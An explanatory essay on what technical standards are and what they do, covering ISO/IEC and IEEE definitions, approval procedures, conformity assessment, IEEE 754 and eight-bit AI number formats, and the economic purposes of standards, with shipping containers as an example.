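# What technical standards are for: interoperability, baselines, measuring progress and uniform requirements, from the IEEE's definition to advanced AI

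## What is a technical standard?

A technical standard is a published document that specifies how to make, test, describe or manage something. Standards exist for screw threads, tyres, shipping containers, bank cards and computer networks. Committees of experts write most of them under the rules of organisations called standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

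The standard for the British mains plug, for example, is BS 1363, a five-part series from BSI, the British national standards body. It sets requirements for safety, construction, electrical and mechanical testing, dimensions and markings. Part 1 covers fused 13-ampere plugs with insulating sleeves on two of the pins, according to BSI's overview of the series, *BS 1363*. The requirements are detailed. According to *Technical Bulletin 2023 Revision of BS 1363 Series*, from the manufacturers' trade association BEAMA, brass parts that carry current must now contain at least 58 per cent copper, and anyone who runs the overload test on a rewireable plug must first fit it with a 13-ampere fuse. A firm that makes sockets relies on every plug maker to keep to the same dimensions, though the firms may never have dealt with each other. The person who plugs in a kettle also relies on the standard, almost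 certainly without having read it.

### The ISO/IEC definition

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its counterpart for electrical technology, define a standard in their joint vocabulary, Guide 2, as a "document, established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". The document provides "rules, guidelines or characteristics for activities or their results" "for common and repeated use", and is "aimed at the achievement of the optimum degree of order in a given context". This edition of Guide 2 (ISO/IEC, 2004) is still current, having been confirmed in a review that began in August 2024. Roberts and Ziosi quote and adopt its definition in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*

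"Document" is the least restrictive term in the definition. HZN's *Concepts, terms, definitions*, a glossary from the Croatian Standards Institute that uses the same wording, defines a document as any medium with information recorded on it, so a database can qualify as well as a booklet. ISO's 1976 definition also required the document to be available to the public. The 2004 wording does not require this, and ISO and the IEC charge for most of their standards.

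Guide 2 defines consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests", reached through a process that tries to take in every party's view and reconcile conflicting arguments. ISO/IEC (2026) repeat this definition in the *Directives, Part 1*, their rulebook for committees. The committee's leaders judge whether an objection comes from an important part of those interests. If it does, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but the objector has no veto. A document can therefore count as a consensus document even if a determined minority still opposes it.

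The phrase "recognized body" does not specify who recognises it. In practice, governments do, as does the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose agreement on technical barriers to trade requires member states to base their technical regulations on international standards where they can. Roberts and Ziosi name three principal bodies with formal WTO recognition: ISO, the IEC and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). The ITU is a United Nations agency whose main members are governments. ISO and the IEC are private organisations whose members are national bodies such as BSI in Britain, DIN in Germany and ANSI in the United States. Büthe and Mattli put ISO and the IEC's joint share of international product standards at about 80 per cent in *Standards for global markets* (2010) and at 85 per cent in The Regulatory Review's *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011).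 Europe has its own regional bodies, CEN and CENELEC. The IEEE, an engineers' professional society with its own definition of a standard, lets individuals and companies join directly instead of having one member per country.

The phrase "common and repeated use" distinguishes a standard from instructions for a single job. An architect's drawings for one house set technical requirements, but they aren't meant to be used again. Guide 2 uses a separate term, technical specification, for any document that prescribes technical requirements for a product, process or service. A technical specification may be a standard, part of a standard, or neither.

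The vaguest phrase in the definition is "optimum degree of order", which doesn't mean as much order as possible. Car and bicycle tyres, for example, come in a limited number of standard sizes; a single size would be more orderly, but useless to most people. A4 paper is an example of a committee choosing well. *Why A4?* (Sparks, 2022) gives its size as 210 by 297 millimetres, and Kuhn explains the reason for these unusual dimensions. If a sheet of height *h* and width *w* is cut in half across its height, the half-sheet has height *w* and width *h*/2. The two have the same shape only if *h*/*w* = 2*w*/*h*, which means *h*/*w* must be the square root of two, about 1.414. Two A4 pages can therefore be shrunk to fit neatly on one A4 sheet.

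The words "in a given context" matter too. Americans use letter paper, which is slightly shorter and wider than A4, and it works well as a standard within the United States. Büthe and Mattli point out that most people did not know of the mismatch until they began sending files to colleagues abroad, whose printers then prompted them for paper they did not have.

### A wider definition

The political scientists Büthe and Mattli use a broader definition in their 2011 book *New Global Rulers*. In the passage that Roberts and Ziosi quote, international standards are "rules established by expert bodies" that prescribe, by law or merely in fact, the quality or performance of a practice, procedure or product. This definition requires neither consensus nor a recognised body, so a standard can also come from an open-source community or a consortium, which is a group of firms that pool their work on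 a shared technical problem.

The choice between the two definitions affects how many documents count as standards for AI, though it hardly matters for plugs. An advanced AI system is either a general-purpose model near the limit of current capability, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT, or an agent, which is a program that uses such a model to carry out tasks on its own. Developers update these systems often, and other firms build products on them for many sectors. Much of the written guidance on these systems comes from outside the traditional standards bodies: from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium; MLCommons, an engineering consortium that publishes benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule); and government AI safety and security institutes. Roberts and Ziosi observe that such documents often function much as formal standards do. Many of them count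 as standards under the wider definition but not under the narrow one, which therefore leaves far fewer standards for advanced AI.

Roberts and Ziosi prefer the narrow definition because the wide one covers too great a variety of documents for a focused analysis. There is also a legal reason to separate the two groups, since the WTO's preference for international standards does not extend to everything a consortium publishes. Readers also know that national bodies voted on an ISO document and that somebody had to answer the objections, whereas they have to find out how a consortium produced its document. But a rule that every firm follows has its effects whoever wrote it. It seems best to use "standard" for any published document meant for common and repeated use, and to say each time who wrote it and how.

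### Kinds of standard

In measurement, a standard is an agreed reference. The kilogram is a standard in this sense because scales are calibrated against one reference through a chain of comparisons. Until 2019 that reference was a metal cylinder in a vault near Paris; since then scientists have derived the unit from a constant of nature. BS 1363, by contrast, is a documentary standard, a text. The two kinds depend on each other. AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance*, an introduction from a British project on AI standardisation, describes measurement standards as reference points on which test and performance standards can build. For example, a rule that brass must be 58 per cent copper is of little use if two laboratories measure copper differently.

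Committees are not the only source of documentary standards. Büthe and Mattli distinguish four routes:

- A government agency with sole authority over a subject writes a specification itself and may impose it.
- Several agencies write rival specifications, and one wins, for example because it controls the market that producers most want to enter.
- Firms compete with their own specifications until buyers settle the matter, as happened with Microsoft Windows and the Blu-ray disc. The winner is a *de facto* standard, one that holds through use and not through anyone's approval.
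- A broad range of interested parties agree on a specification in a private body that all of them accept as the proper forum. The result is a consensus standard.

In most industries and most countries, on their account, the committee route matters most for products.

Standards also differ in what they specify. The copper rule is a design requirement, because it dictates how the maker builds the plug. A performance requirement dictates a result, such as a plug withstanding a given overload, and lets the maker use any construction that achieves it. A test-method standard gives laboratories a common procedure for checking that result, down to the fuse in the plug. Terminology standards define words, as ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) does for AI, including a section on bias and fairness. Management-system standards cover how an organisation runs its processes, as ISO 9001 does for quality and ISO/IEC 42001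 does for AI. A single document can combine several kinds, as BS 1363 does with design requirements and test methods.

### From draft to published standard

Procedures vary between bodies, but AI Standards Hub finds the same six broad stages at ISO, BSI, the ITU and the IEEE. Each procedure begins with a proposal, whose backers must show that the work is necessary. The ISO and IEC procedure is worth following in detail because so many other standards derive from it. ISO (2026) announced in May that a single set of rules applies to both organisations from 5 October 2026.

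Under ISO/IEC's rules, a project formally starts with a vote on a proposal, though a preliminary study may come first. The committee's participating members vote; these are the national bodies that have undertaken to work actively on its subject. Two-thirds of those voting must be in favour, and at least four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, must commit experts to the project. A working group of these experts then writes a draft. The committee's members normally have eight weeks to comment on it, and the group revises the text until the chair judges that there is consensus. The committee may skip this stage if its leaders think the draft is ready.

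In the enquiry stage, which comes next, all national bodies have twelve weeks to vote on the draft, including those that took no part in writing it. ISO says its members first show the draft to the widest possible range of national stakeholders and base their vote on the comments. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes of participating members are positive and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count.

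Suppose 30 participating members vote 21 to 9 in favour of a draft, and 15 other national bodies vote 12 to 3 in favour. Support among the participating members is 70 per cent, which is enough for the first test. But 12 of the 45 votes, or 26.7 per cent, are negative, so the draft fails. It would have passed if one of the 12 bodies that voted against it had voted for it.

A draft that passes without technical changes goes straight to publication. If the group makes technical changes, the draft usually goes to a final six-week vote with the same two thresholds. The central office cancels any project that does not reach this approval stage within 36 months, though the deadline can be extended once, by up to 12 months.

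Anyone with a stake in the subject can in principle take part in setting a standard. Büthe and Mattli write that the participants in product standards are mainly the firms that make the product or buy it as a component, and that non-commercial interests tend to be under-represented.

### How a voluntary document comes to bind

Most standards are voluntary. BSI and ISO cannot pass laws, so a manufacturer can ignore their standards without breaking any rule. Büthe and Mattli use this to distinguish standards from regulations. Firms still comply when customers care whether a product meets a standard. For example, a person buying a gas stove may want to know that its oven meets a standard meant to prevent heat from expanding the parts and causing a leak.

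Any obligation to follow a standard comes from someone other than the body that wrote it, usually in one of three forms. The most visible is law. In Britain, *The Plugs and Sockets etc. (Safety) Regulations 1994*, as first made, required a standard plug to be of a type approved by a notified body, an outside organisation officially recognised for the task, which had to satisfy itself that the type conformed to BS 1363. Under *The Electrical Equipment (Safety) Regulations 2016*, an appliance with a flexible lead and plug for a British socket must come with a correctly fitted standard plug, or with a foreign plug inside a suitable fused converter. BSI wrote the technical content, and the state made it compulsory by citing it. The European Union's AI Act is less direct, in that a firm that follows certain European standards will be presumed to comply with the law.

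The second form is contract. Once a purchase order names a standard, a supplier who departs from it has broken the agreement, even if the law doesn't require the standard. The third is procurement, in which a government department or another large buyer requires suppliers to comply before they can compete for an order. A dominant firm can change the behaviour of a whole supply chain this way. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that the mechanism will be as strong for AI, because the buyers of a general-purpose model are spread over many sectors and none has the same leverage over its developer.

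However a standard becomes binding, someone has to check whether it has been met. This checking is called conformity assessment. The maker can do it and declare the result, or an outside body can do it and issue a written certification. Under the 1994 Regulations, the notified body had to judge the type of plug and also inspect or test samples to see whether the manufacturer could reasonably be expected to keep its production up to standard.

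IEEE's *Standards* describes the usual division of labour. A testing framework sets the methods, the pass and fail criteria and the measurement tolerances. A laboratory applies them and issues a report, which a certification body uses to decide whether the product may carry a mark. Accreditation is a check on the laboratory itself, and another standard, ISO/IEC 17025, covers the competence of testing and calibration laboratories.

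A certificate is evidence only about what its standard covers. BS 1363 covers the plug itself, while ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages its work on AI, so a model from a company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 could still behave badly.

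## What does the IEEE's definition say, and what does it leave open?

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is, by its own account, the largest professional association in the world. Its standards body is the IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA). IEEE says it has more than 1,300 active standards and at least 800 more under development, in fields from power systems to biomedical devices. The most familiar are probably the 802 standards, which cover Ethernet and Wi-Fi.

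### The definition, term by term

The IEEE has published several definitions of a standard. In the most ambitious, which it uses for teaching, standards are "published documents" containing specifications and procedures "designed to ensure the reliability" of what people use every day, from materials and products to methods and services.

The word "published" excludes a company's private rulebook. It also excludes drafts. IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual* requires every draft to carry a notice that nobody may use it to claim conformity. But the definition doesn't specify who must publish a standard. It doesn't mention consensus or a recognised body, both of which ISO and the IEC require in theirs, so a document that one AI company writes alone and puts on its website could satisfy it. The IEEE probably doesn't intend this, because further down the same page it describes technical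 standards much more narrowly, as formal documents that come out of "an accredited consensus process".

Specifications state what a thing must be, and procedures state how to do something, such as run a test. In BS 1363, the minimum copper content is a specification and the overload test is a procedure. The two words cover most but not quite all of what the IEEE publishes. Its list of types of standard begins with lists of terms, definitions and symbols, and a glossary is neither a product specification nor a procedure.

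The page does not define "reliability". Reliability engineers use the word for the probability that an item does its job for a given time under given conditions. A part with a reliability of 0.99 over a year has a one in a hundred chance of failing in that year. A machine that depends on 50 such parts, each failing independently, has a probability of 0.99^50, or about 0.61, of lasting the year without a failure. Few standards guarantee a number of this kind, and the IEEE seems to use the word more loosely. Its general page about standards describes products that "perform predictably" and are fit for their purpose. These are separate properties, since a clock that loses exactly ten minutes a day performs predictably but is not fit for keeping time.

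The educational definition also lists product functionality and compatibility, interoperability, consumer safety and public health as aims. Compatible products fit together or work side by side, as a plug fits a socket, while interoperable ones exchange information and use it. The definition uses weaker verbs for these aims. Standards are designed to "ensure" reliability but only "support" safety and health, which is reasonable given how much safety depends on installers, users and regulators. Later, the IEEE lists easier comparison between competing products as a benefit, along with faster product development and more trade.

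IEEE SA's *Where Life Meets Standards* also gives a plainer definition for the general public, in which standards are "documents that establish an agreed way of doing something". This definition fits more cases because it doesn't include a claim about results. A4, for example, is an agreed way of cutting paper, but it doesn't make the paper reliable.

### From "ensure" to "maximize"

A later version of the educational definition, circulated in a repost, replaces "ensure" with "maximize". Another IEEE teaching page keeps "ensure". The difference matters because IEEE SA has given its authors detailed advice on these words.

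The *2014 IEEE-SA Standards Style Manual* (IEEE SA, 2014) advises against guarantees wherever unforeseen circumstances could change the outcome. It calls for modifying words such as "ensure", "guarantee" and "always" if they are inaccurate, and "maximize" is one of its suggested substitutes. But IEEE SA (2021) includes "maximize" and "minimize" among the words to check, and proposes "reduce" or "improve" instead.

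Training slides from IEEE SA apply the advice to real sentences. One draft required separate boxes for double reels to "ensure" protection during shipment, and the slides change the verb to "improve". Another had a contractor perform factory tests to "ensure" that goods met the specification. The slides change this to "verify", which is right because a test can show whether goods conform but can't make them conform.

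Someone at the IEEE may have rewritten the definition to follow the 2014 manual, but this is a fairly weak inference from the matching words. The manual governs drafts of standards, not web pages for students, and the IEEE does not appear to have explained the change. The new wording is also not much more accurate than the old, and "improve" would have been closer to the truth than either verb. Maximizing reliability means making it as high as possible whatever the cost, which committees don't do. BSI could keep requiring thicker brass in every plug, but at some point the extra cost and weight are not worth it.

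IEEE SA applies the same caution to "safe". Authors should avoid the word unless tests have shown the practice to be safe in all cases, which is typically not so, according to the manual. They may write "safer" if they can show that the practice is safer.

### What "shall", "should" and "may" commit a user to

The wording matters even more in the requirements themselves, where four ordinary verbs have fixed meanings.

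| Verb | Meaning in the manual | Effect on a firm that claims to conform |
| --- | --- | --- |
| shall | is required to | The firm has to do it, without deviation |
| should | is recommended that | The firm can do something else and still conform |
| may | is permitted to | The firm can do it or not |
| can | is able to | None; the sentence states a possibility |

A voluntary standard can contain mandatory requirements because they apply only to those who claim to conform. Suppose a standard for testing chatbots stated that the tester shall report the number of attempts at each question, should make at least ten, and may put the questions in any order. A tester who makes three attempts at each question and reports the number would conform, while one who makes a hundred and leaves the number out would not, even though the second test may well be better.

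Only the normative text in a standard defines what conformity involves. IEEE SA separates it from informative text, which is there to help the reader. The introduction and any notes to tables are informative, but footnotes to tables are normative, so a reader has to check whether the text under a table is a note or a footnote to know whether it counts towards conformity.

The verb also distinguishes the kinds of document. IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual* defines a standard, in the strict sense, as a document with mandatory requirements, normally stated with "shall". A recommended practice presents the IEEE's preferred procedures and positions, usually with "should". A guide suggests alternative approaches to good practice but makes no clear-cut recommendation. People commonly call all three IEEE standards, as does the manual. A company that claims to follow an IEEE standard may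 therefore be following a guide, which contains little or nothing to conform to.

Even the committees have found the distinction hard to keep. IEEE PSRC's *“Standards” Word Usage* (2020), the slides from a January 2020 discussion by the IEEE's committee on power-system relays, compares writing a guide to a father teaching his son to drive. If the father says "you should stop at stop signs", the son asks why. If he says that failing to stop could mean a ticket, an accident or the loss of a licence, the son can work out for himself that he should stop. On this view, a guide should describe consequences and leave the decision to the engineer. The slides also say that neither the committee nor IEEE SA had consistently caught misused verbs, so a "should" in an older guide may be stronger or weaker than the official definition.

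A trial-use document can be any of the three kinds, but it expires after three years. IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual* gives three reasons for issuing one: a technology so new that its concepts are still developing, a wish for comments from a broader community, and a proposed standard with many negative votes that the committee cannot resolve. A trial-use document goes through the same ballot as any other standard. The deadline for comments must fall at least a year before the expiry date, so users have at most two years to report problems. The committee can then start a revision to turn it into a full standard. Otherwise, the document becomes inactive when it expires, and IEEE SA no longer reviews it for accuracy. Ordinary standards also become inactive if ten years pass without a revision.

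### Can a document make a product reliable?

A published standard improves products only if its content is sound, manufacturers adopt it, and somebody checks that they have done what it requires. Suppose that a standard would prevent 80 per cent of the failures in some device if every maker followed it exactly. The makers of 70 per cent of the devices adopt it, and 90 per cent of their devices conform. If all the devices were equally prone to fail beforehand, the standard prevents 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 of the failures, or about half. Even a standard that prevented every failure in a conforming device would raise this only to 63 per cent. A committee can therefore write an excellent standard and still have a modest effect.

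The IEEE does not promise that its standards are sound. The notices printed in them state that IEEE "does not independently evaluate, test, or verify the accuracy" of the information they contain, and that the standards "do not guarantee or ensure safety, security, health, or environmental protection". The educational definition uses the same verb, "ensure", about reliability. The 2021 style manual requires every draft to include the notices and forbids committees to alter them.

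The IEEE does control the procedure. No category of interest, such as producers or users, may make up more than a third of the group that votes on a draft. If somebody appeals to the Standards Board, the appeal panel considers only whether the committee broke the rules, and the board's officers send technical complaints back to the ordinary comment process. The soundness of the content therefore depends on the volunteers who write and vote on it. A mixed group of experts is good at catching errors that at least one of them has reason to notice, but much worse at catching mistakes that the whole field shares. Shared mistakes are likely to be more common in a young field such as the testing of advanced AI systems.

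A fair defence of the definition is that "designed to ensure" describes a purpose, not a result. A locksmith can design a lock to keep burglars out without promising that it will. Read this way, the definition is consistent with the disclaimer, and the only mistake is to infer that a product made to a standard must be reliable.

Like BSI and ISO, the IEEE cannot compel anyone to adopt its standards. It has somewhat more influence over checking compliance. IEEE SA's *Driving Technology Forward for More Than a Century* describes a conformity assessment programme that links the writing of some standards to the testing of products against them. According to the IEEE's general page on standards, the requirements would remain "aspirational" without testing and accreditation. A committee can also require independent assessment in a standard for reasons of health, safety or environmental protection,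 but it cannot name the assessor. Someone else therefore chooses the assessor and partly determines how rigorous the assessment is.

### IEEE 754 and the sum of 0.1 and 0.2

IEEE 754 is the standard for floating-point arithmetic, which nearly all computers use for numbers with fractions. The computer stores a sign, some significant digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. In the 1970s each manufacturer did this differently. IBM's mainframes used powers of 16, for example, and DEC's VAX computers used powers of 2, so the same program could give different answers on different machines. The IEEE approved the standard in 1985, and the 2019 edition replaced earlier versions.

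The standard specifies formats first. Double precision uses 64 bits: one for the sign *s*, 11 for the exponent *e* and 52 for the fraction *f*. For ordinary numbers, the value is

(−1)^*s* × (1 + *f*/2^52) × 2^(*e* − 1023).

The lowest and highest exponents are reserved for zero, extremely small numbers, infinities and NaN ("not a number"), which represents results such as zero divided by zero.

It then specifies rounding. For addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots, the machine must return the exact answer rounded once. By default it rounds to the nearest number available in the format. If two are equally near, it takes the one whose last bit is zero.

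Both parts are needed to explain why a computer adds 0.1 and 0.2 and gets 0.30000000000000004. One tenth has no finite expansion in binary, just as one third has none in decimal, so the machine stores the nearest number it can:

- 0.1 becomes 7,205,759,403,792,794 / 2^56, which is very slightly too large.
- 0.2 becomes the same numerator over 2^55, also slightly too large.
- Their exact sum is 21,617,278,211,378,382 / 2^56.

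Between a quarter and a half, however, double precision can represent only multiples of 1/2^54. In those units the sum is 5,404,319,552,844,595.5, exactly halfway between two representable numbers. Under the rule for ties, it is rounded to the even numerator, which ends in 596. The closest representable number to 0.3 has the numerator ending in 595, so the computed sum and the stored 0.3 are neighbours. Languages such as Python and JavaScript print enough digits to distinguish a number from its neighbours, so the difference appears in the seventeenth decimal place.

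The rule for rounding ties exists so that every conforming machine using double precision makes the same error, even though a machine that rounded ties downwards would print 0.3 and look more reliable to most people. A programmer can test a calculation on one computer and know what the same steps will produce on another, and a mathematician can work out in advance how large the error may become. This is the predictable performance described on the IEEE's general page, although the answer in this case is slightly wrong.

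The standard fixes the result of each addition but leaves the order of additions to the program, and the order can change the total. Adding 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, but adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. The chips that run AI models split long sums among many processors, and the order can change from one run to the next, so the same model can produce slightly different numbers on the same conforming hardware.

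The best-known case of failed checking is Intel's Pentium processor. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely traced inconsistencies in his results to the chip, which divided certain numbers wrongly. It gave 4,195,835 / 3,145,727 as about 1.33374, when the answer is about 1.33382. Intel had left five entries out of a table that the chip used for division. The company eventually offered replacements and took a $475 million charge. The standard was sound and Intel had adopted it, but Intel's tests missed the fault. The standard still helped once the fault was known, because it set one correct answer for each division, so Intel couldn't call its result a design choice.

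### Eight-bit numbers and IEEE P3109

Neural networks use billions of numbers but can work with approximate values, so developers save memory and time by storing each number in fewer bits. The smallest format in IEEE 754 uses 16 bits. An eight-bit format has only 256 possible bit patterns, and each bit given to the exponent widens the range but leaves one fewer bit for precision.

Chip makers divided the bits differently. In 2022 Nvidia, Arm and Intel proposed two formats, E4M3 and E5M2, named for their numbers of exponent and fraction bits. The Open Compute Project, an industry consortium, published a specification for both in 2023. Graphcore, AMD and Qualcomm had backed a rival pair, which AMD built into its MI300 chips. The rival E4M3 divides the bits the same way but subtracts 8 from the stored exponent, while the consortium's subtracts 7.

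| Format | Largest number | 300 is stored as | The byte 01000000 means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E4M3, Open Compute Project | 448 | 288 | 2 |
| E5M2, Open Compute Project | 57,344 | 320 | 2 |
| E4M3, version in AMD's MI300 | 240 | 240 or NaN, depending on the settings | 1 |

The format in the last column causes more trouble. If someone copies a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) from the first format to the third without converting them, every ordinary weight is halved. The byte 10000000 also changes from negative zero to NaN, which can spoil any calculation that uses it. vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, corrects for this by replacing that byte and doubling the weights' scaling factor. The fix is simple for programmers who know about the mismatch, but IEEE 754 had made such fixes unnecessary for number formats with more bits.

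IEEE P3109 is the society's project to standardise arithmetic formats for machine learning. The P marks a project, as it does in P3419, a project on evaluating language models. The working group's interim reports describe a family of formats in which the designer chooses how many bits to use for precision, along with rules for rounding and for numbers too large to represent. Each format has a single zero and a single NaN. In 2025 P3109 was still a draft, so nobody could claim conformity to it.

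P3109's prospects are uncertain even if the text is excellent. Intel began selling a chip based on the draft of IEEE 754 in 1980, five years before the IEEE approved the standard, so the standard and the leading product developed together. For eight-bit numbers, the products came before the standard. The interim reports' eight-bit format with four bits of precision and room for infinities has a maximum of 224, which matches none of the formats in the table. AMD has since adopted the Open Compute Project's formats in its MI350 chips, the generation after the MI300, so the main mismatch is already disappearing without an IEEE standard. P3109 may matter more for its rounding rules and its formats smaller than eight bits than for the range of its eight-bit numbers.

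## Which problems do standards solve?

Standards serve four main purposes. They let separately built systems work together, set minimum requirements, make results comparable so that people can measure progress, and make requirements uniform across firms and countries. There is no official list of purposes, and economists, political scientists and government agencies sort standards differently depending on what they want to explain.

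### Three classifications

Economists start from what a standard does to a market. Blind (2022), in *Standards and innovation*, traces their approach to work by Paul David in 1987 and their first explicit list to Peter Swann in 2000. On Blind's account, standards codify knowledge, reduce variety, secure quality and achieve compatibility. Swann (2010), in *The Economics of Standardization*, a report for the British government, gives the usual four purposes as variety reduction, quality, compatibility and measurement. He adds four more, which are codified knowledge, health and safety, the environment, and "vision", meaning a public statement of where a new industry is likely to go. ETSI's *Role of standards in ICT*, a set of teaching slides from the European telecommunications standards body, combines information and measurement in one category. Knowledge and measurement overlap because a test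 method both records knowledge and provides a way of measuring.

Scholars of international relations ask why people fail to get what they want without a standard. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *International "Standards" and International Governance*, draw two distinctions. One is between coordination problems, in which everyone does best by making the same choice, and prisoner's dilemmas, in which everyone would gain if all made a sacrifice but each does better by leaving it to the others. The other is between effects that come from physical things or technology and effects that come from public policy. Together they give four kinds of problem, which Roberts and Ziosi describe from the 2001 version of the work:

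- Technological interconnectivity: equipment has to fit together, as railway track does.
- Transactional interconnectivity: organisations find it easier to deal with each other if they use the same contracts and procedures. Licences that set terms for sharing AI models are an example.
- Physical externalities: one party's conduct directly affects another, as pollution does. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction.
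- Policy externalities: one jurisdiction's laws affect people in another, as when companies follow European Union rules even in their business outside Europe.

In *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024), NIST, the US standards institute, gives a shorter list for AI: standards help people agree on concepts and terms, set norms for governance and accountability, and measure and evaluate systems in comparable ways. NIST describes this as a "trailing edge" role, meaning that the standards deal with technologies already gaining traction. Unlike mobile phones, which need a shared protocol to connect, chatbots can answer questions without any standard.

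The lists fit the four purposes fairly well, but not perfectly.

| Purpose | Abbott and Snidal | Economists' list | NIST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Letting systems work together | Technological and transactional interconnectivity | Compatibility | Shared concepts and terms |
| Setting a minimum | Physical externalities | Quality | Norms for governance and accountability |
| Making results comparable | No category | Information and measurement | Comparable measurement and evaluation |
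| Making requirements the same | Policy externalities | No category | Not among the three functions, but discussed elsewhere in the plan |
| None of the four | None | Variety reduction | None |

The gaps mostly reflect what each group studies. Economists who study markets have less reason to single out conflicts between governments. A buyer who can't compare two products has an information problem, which is neither a coordination problem nor an externality. Some entries also belong in more than one row. Shared terms, for example, are needed both to compare test results and to connect systems.

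The available figures don't show how much each purpose of standards is worth. Swann reports that growth in the number of standards may account for between an eighth and a quarter of productivity growth in the countries studied, which include Britain, Germany and France. These studies count documents, so a plug standard and a glossary carry the same weight. A growing economy may also produce more standards, so the figures are weaker evidence of causation than they appear. There is even less evidence for AI standards. Lane (2024), in *Towards an Approach for Evaluating the Impact of AI Standards*, finds no formal or shared method for measuring how they affect innovation and trust.

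### Who gains from each purpose

The best reason to keep the four purposes apart is that each one solves a different problem, and different people gain from the solution.

Interoperability standards solve a coordination problem. They let manufacturers sell to more customers and let customers mix products from different suppliers. The firm whose design becomes the standard usually gains the most, because only its competitors have to change their products.

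Minimum standards deal with two problems that are easy to confuse. The first is hidden quality. A buyer can't see whether the wiring inside a heater is sound, so a careful manufacturer struggles to charge more than a careless one. A mark that people trust helps both the buyer and the careful manufacturer. Swann cites a 1995 survey that asked about 1,000 British adults how they reassured themselves that household products were safe. The maker's name was the most common answer, at 30 per cent, but 24 per cent mentioned the Kitemark, BSI's certification mark, and 18 per cent mentioned conformity with a British Standard. The second problem is externality. If a factory's smoke harms people downwind, neither the factory nor its customers gain much from a cleaner chimney, and the people who do gain aren't party to the sale.

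Measurement standards help inventors prove to sceptical customers that a new product is better. A firm whose product would measure poorly may prefer that everyone keep publishing figures that can't be compared. Swann describes a study which found that British industries making more use of the national measurement system introduced more new products, though the effect on production processes was less clear.

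Uniform requirements mainly help firms that sell in several countries. Swann gives the example of pallets. Countries use different sizes, so an exporter may have to move goods from one pallet to another and has to stock several kinds. This is especially hard on exporters in the poorest countries, whose goods tend to be worth little per tonne. The equivalent for AI is regulatory interoperability, which means that one set of evidence or practices can satisfy the rules of several jurisdictions. NIST argues that if governments build on the same concepts and metrics, firms can move between markets more easily even where the laws still differ. Domestic firms have reason to oppose this if an unusual national rule protects them from foreign competition.

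### Why safety standards usually need outside pressure

A firm's incentive to follow a standard depends on whether the firm itself gets the benefit. Suppose ten factories share a river. A filter costs its owner £6 a year and saves every factory on the river, including the owner's, £1 a year in water treatment. If all ten fit filters, each saves £10 and pays £6, so it is £4 better off. But any factory that then removes its filter saves £6 and loses only £1. Every owner has the same incentive, so probably none will keep a filter. Publishing a standard for filters changes nothing unless somebody enforces it or customers start to ask about it.

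Suppose that ten firms are considering a common data format. Supporting it costs each firm £6 a year, and each gains £1 a year for every other firm that supports it. If all ten do, each gains £9 and pays £6. A firm that drops the format saves £6 but loses £9, so it is better off staying, and nobody has to inspect it. But the first firm to adopt the format pays £6 and gains nothing, and joining becomes profitable only after seven others have joined. Interoperability standards can therefore fail to catch on, but they tend to hold once enough firms use them.

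Roberts and Ziosi draw the same contrast. Companies need little encouragement to adopt interconnectivity standards because they can see the benefit of aligning their products, but they typically need regulatory, reputational or commercial pressure to adopt standards for physical externalities. This is consistent with Roberts and Ziosi's interviews with 50 experts on AI standards, who said that few organisations adopt international AI standards, with the exception of the management standard ISO/IEC 42001. But the experts also blamed overlap with documents from consortia and government institutes, so weak incentives may not be the only cause. Testimony is the main evidence because there are no public data on who adopts which standard.

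The contrast has exceptions in both directions. A company with by far the largest network may prefer to keep its competitors' products from connecting to it, and safety standards can spread without a law when the buyer is the person at risk, as with the gas stove. Market pressure is therefore likely to do more for the reliability of advanced AI systems than for the safety of outsiders. Customers will notice if a chatbot keeps giving wrong answers, and may switch to another. But a company that criminals attack with the help of an AI model may never have bought anything from the model's developer, in which case it has no business to take elsewhere.

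AI developers have also had less need than phone makers for interoperability standards, the kind that spreads most easily. Roberts and Ziosi see relatively little demand for them outside open-source models. NIST allowed that common interfaces, such as plugins that work with several language models, might become important. They have become more important now that AI agents use other companies' tools.

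### One object, four purposes: the shipping container

The shipping container serves all four purposes. Swann says standard container sizes have greatly reduced the cost of transport and related transactions.

Early container lines chose whatever length suited their own routes. In the United States, Sea-Land used 35-foot boxes and Matson used 24-foot ones, so equipment designed for one company's boxes did not suit the other's. ISO 668, first published in 1968, set common dimensions. The standard width is 2,438 millimetres, or 8 feet. A forty-foot container is 12,192 millimetres long, while a "twenty-foot" container is 6,058 millimetres long, slightly less than its name suggests. The difference is deliberate:

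2 × 6,058 + 76 = 12,192.

Two short containers therefore fit into the space of a long one, with a gap of 76 millimetres between them. Another standard, ISO 1161, specifies the steel fittings at the eight corners. Cranes, lorries and ships' decks all have locks that fit the holes in these fittings, so the crane driver doesn't need to know who made the container or what is in it.

The container also has to meet a minimum strength. In a stack nine high, the bottom container supports eight others. If each of those weighs 24,000 kilograms, the load is 192,000 kilograms, a figure that appears on many containers. A ship's movement adds to the force, so the test multiplies the load by 1.8, to 345,600 kilograms, or 86,400 on each of the four corner posts. Many newer containers can support more. The test doesn't check the weight of the cargo, which some shippers understated. Since July 2016 the International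 Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, has required a verified weight before a packed container goes aboard.

The shorter box is also the basis for the industry's unit of measurement, the twenty-foot equivalent unit (TEU). A forty-foot container counts as two. A ship with 4,000 twenty-foot and 8,000 forty-foot containers carries 12,000 boxes, or 20,000 TEU. Analysts use the unit to compare ports and ships and to track the growth of trade, but it is a rough measure because it doesn't account for whether a container is full or empty, or whether it is a foot taller than usual.

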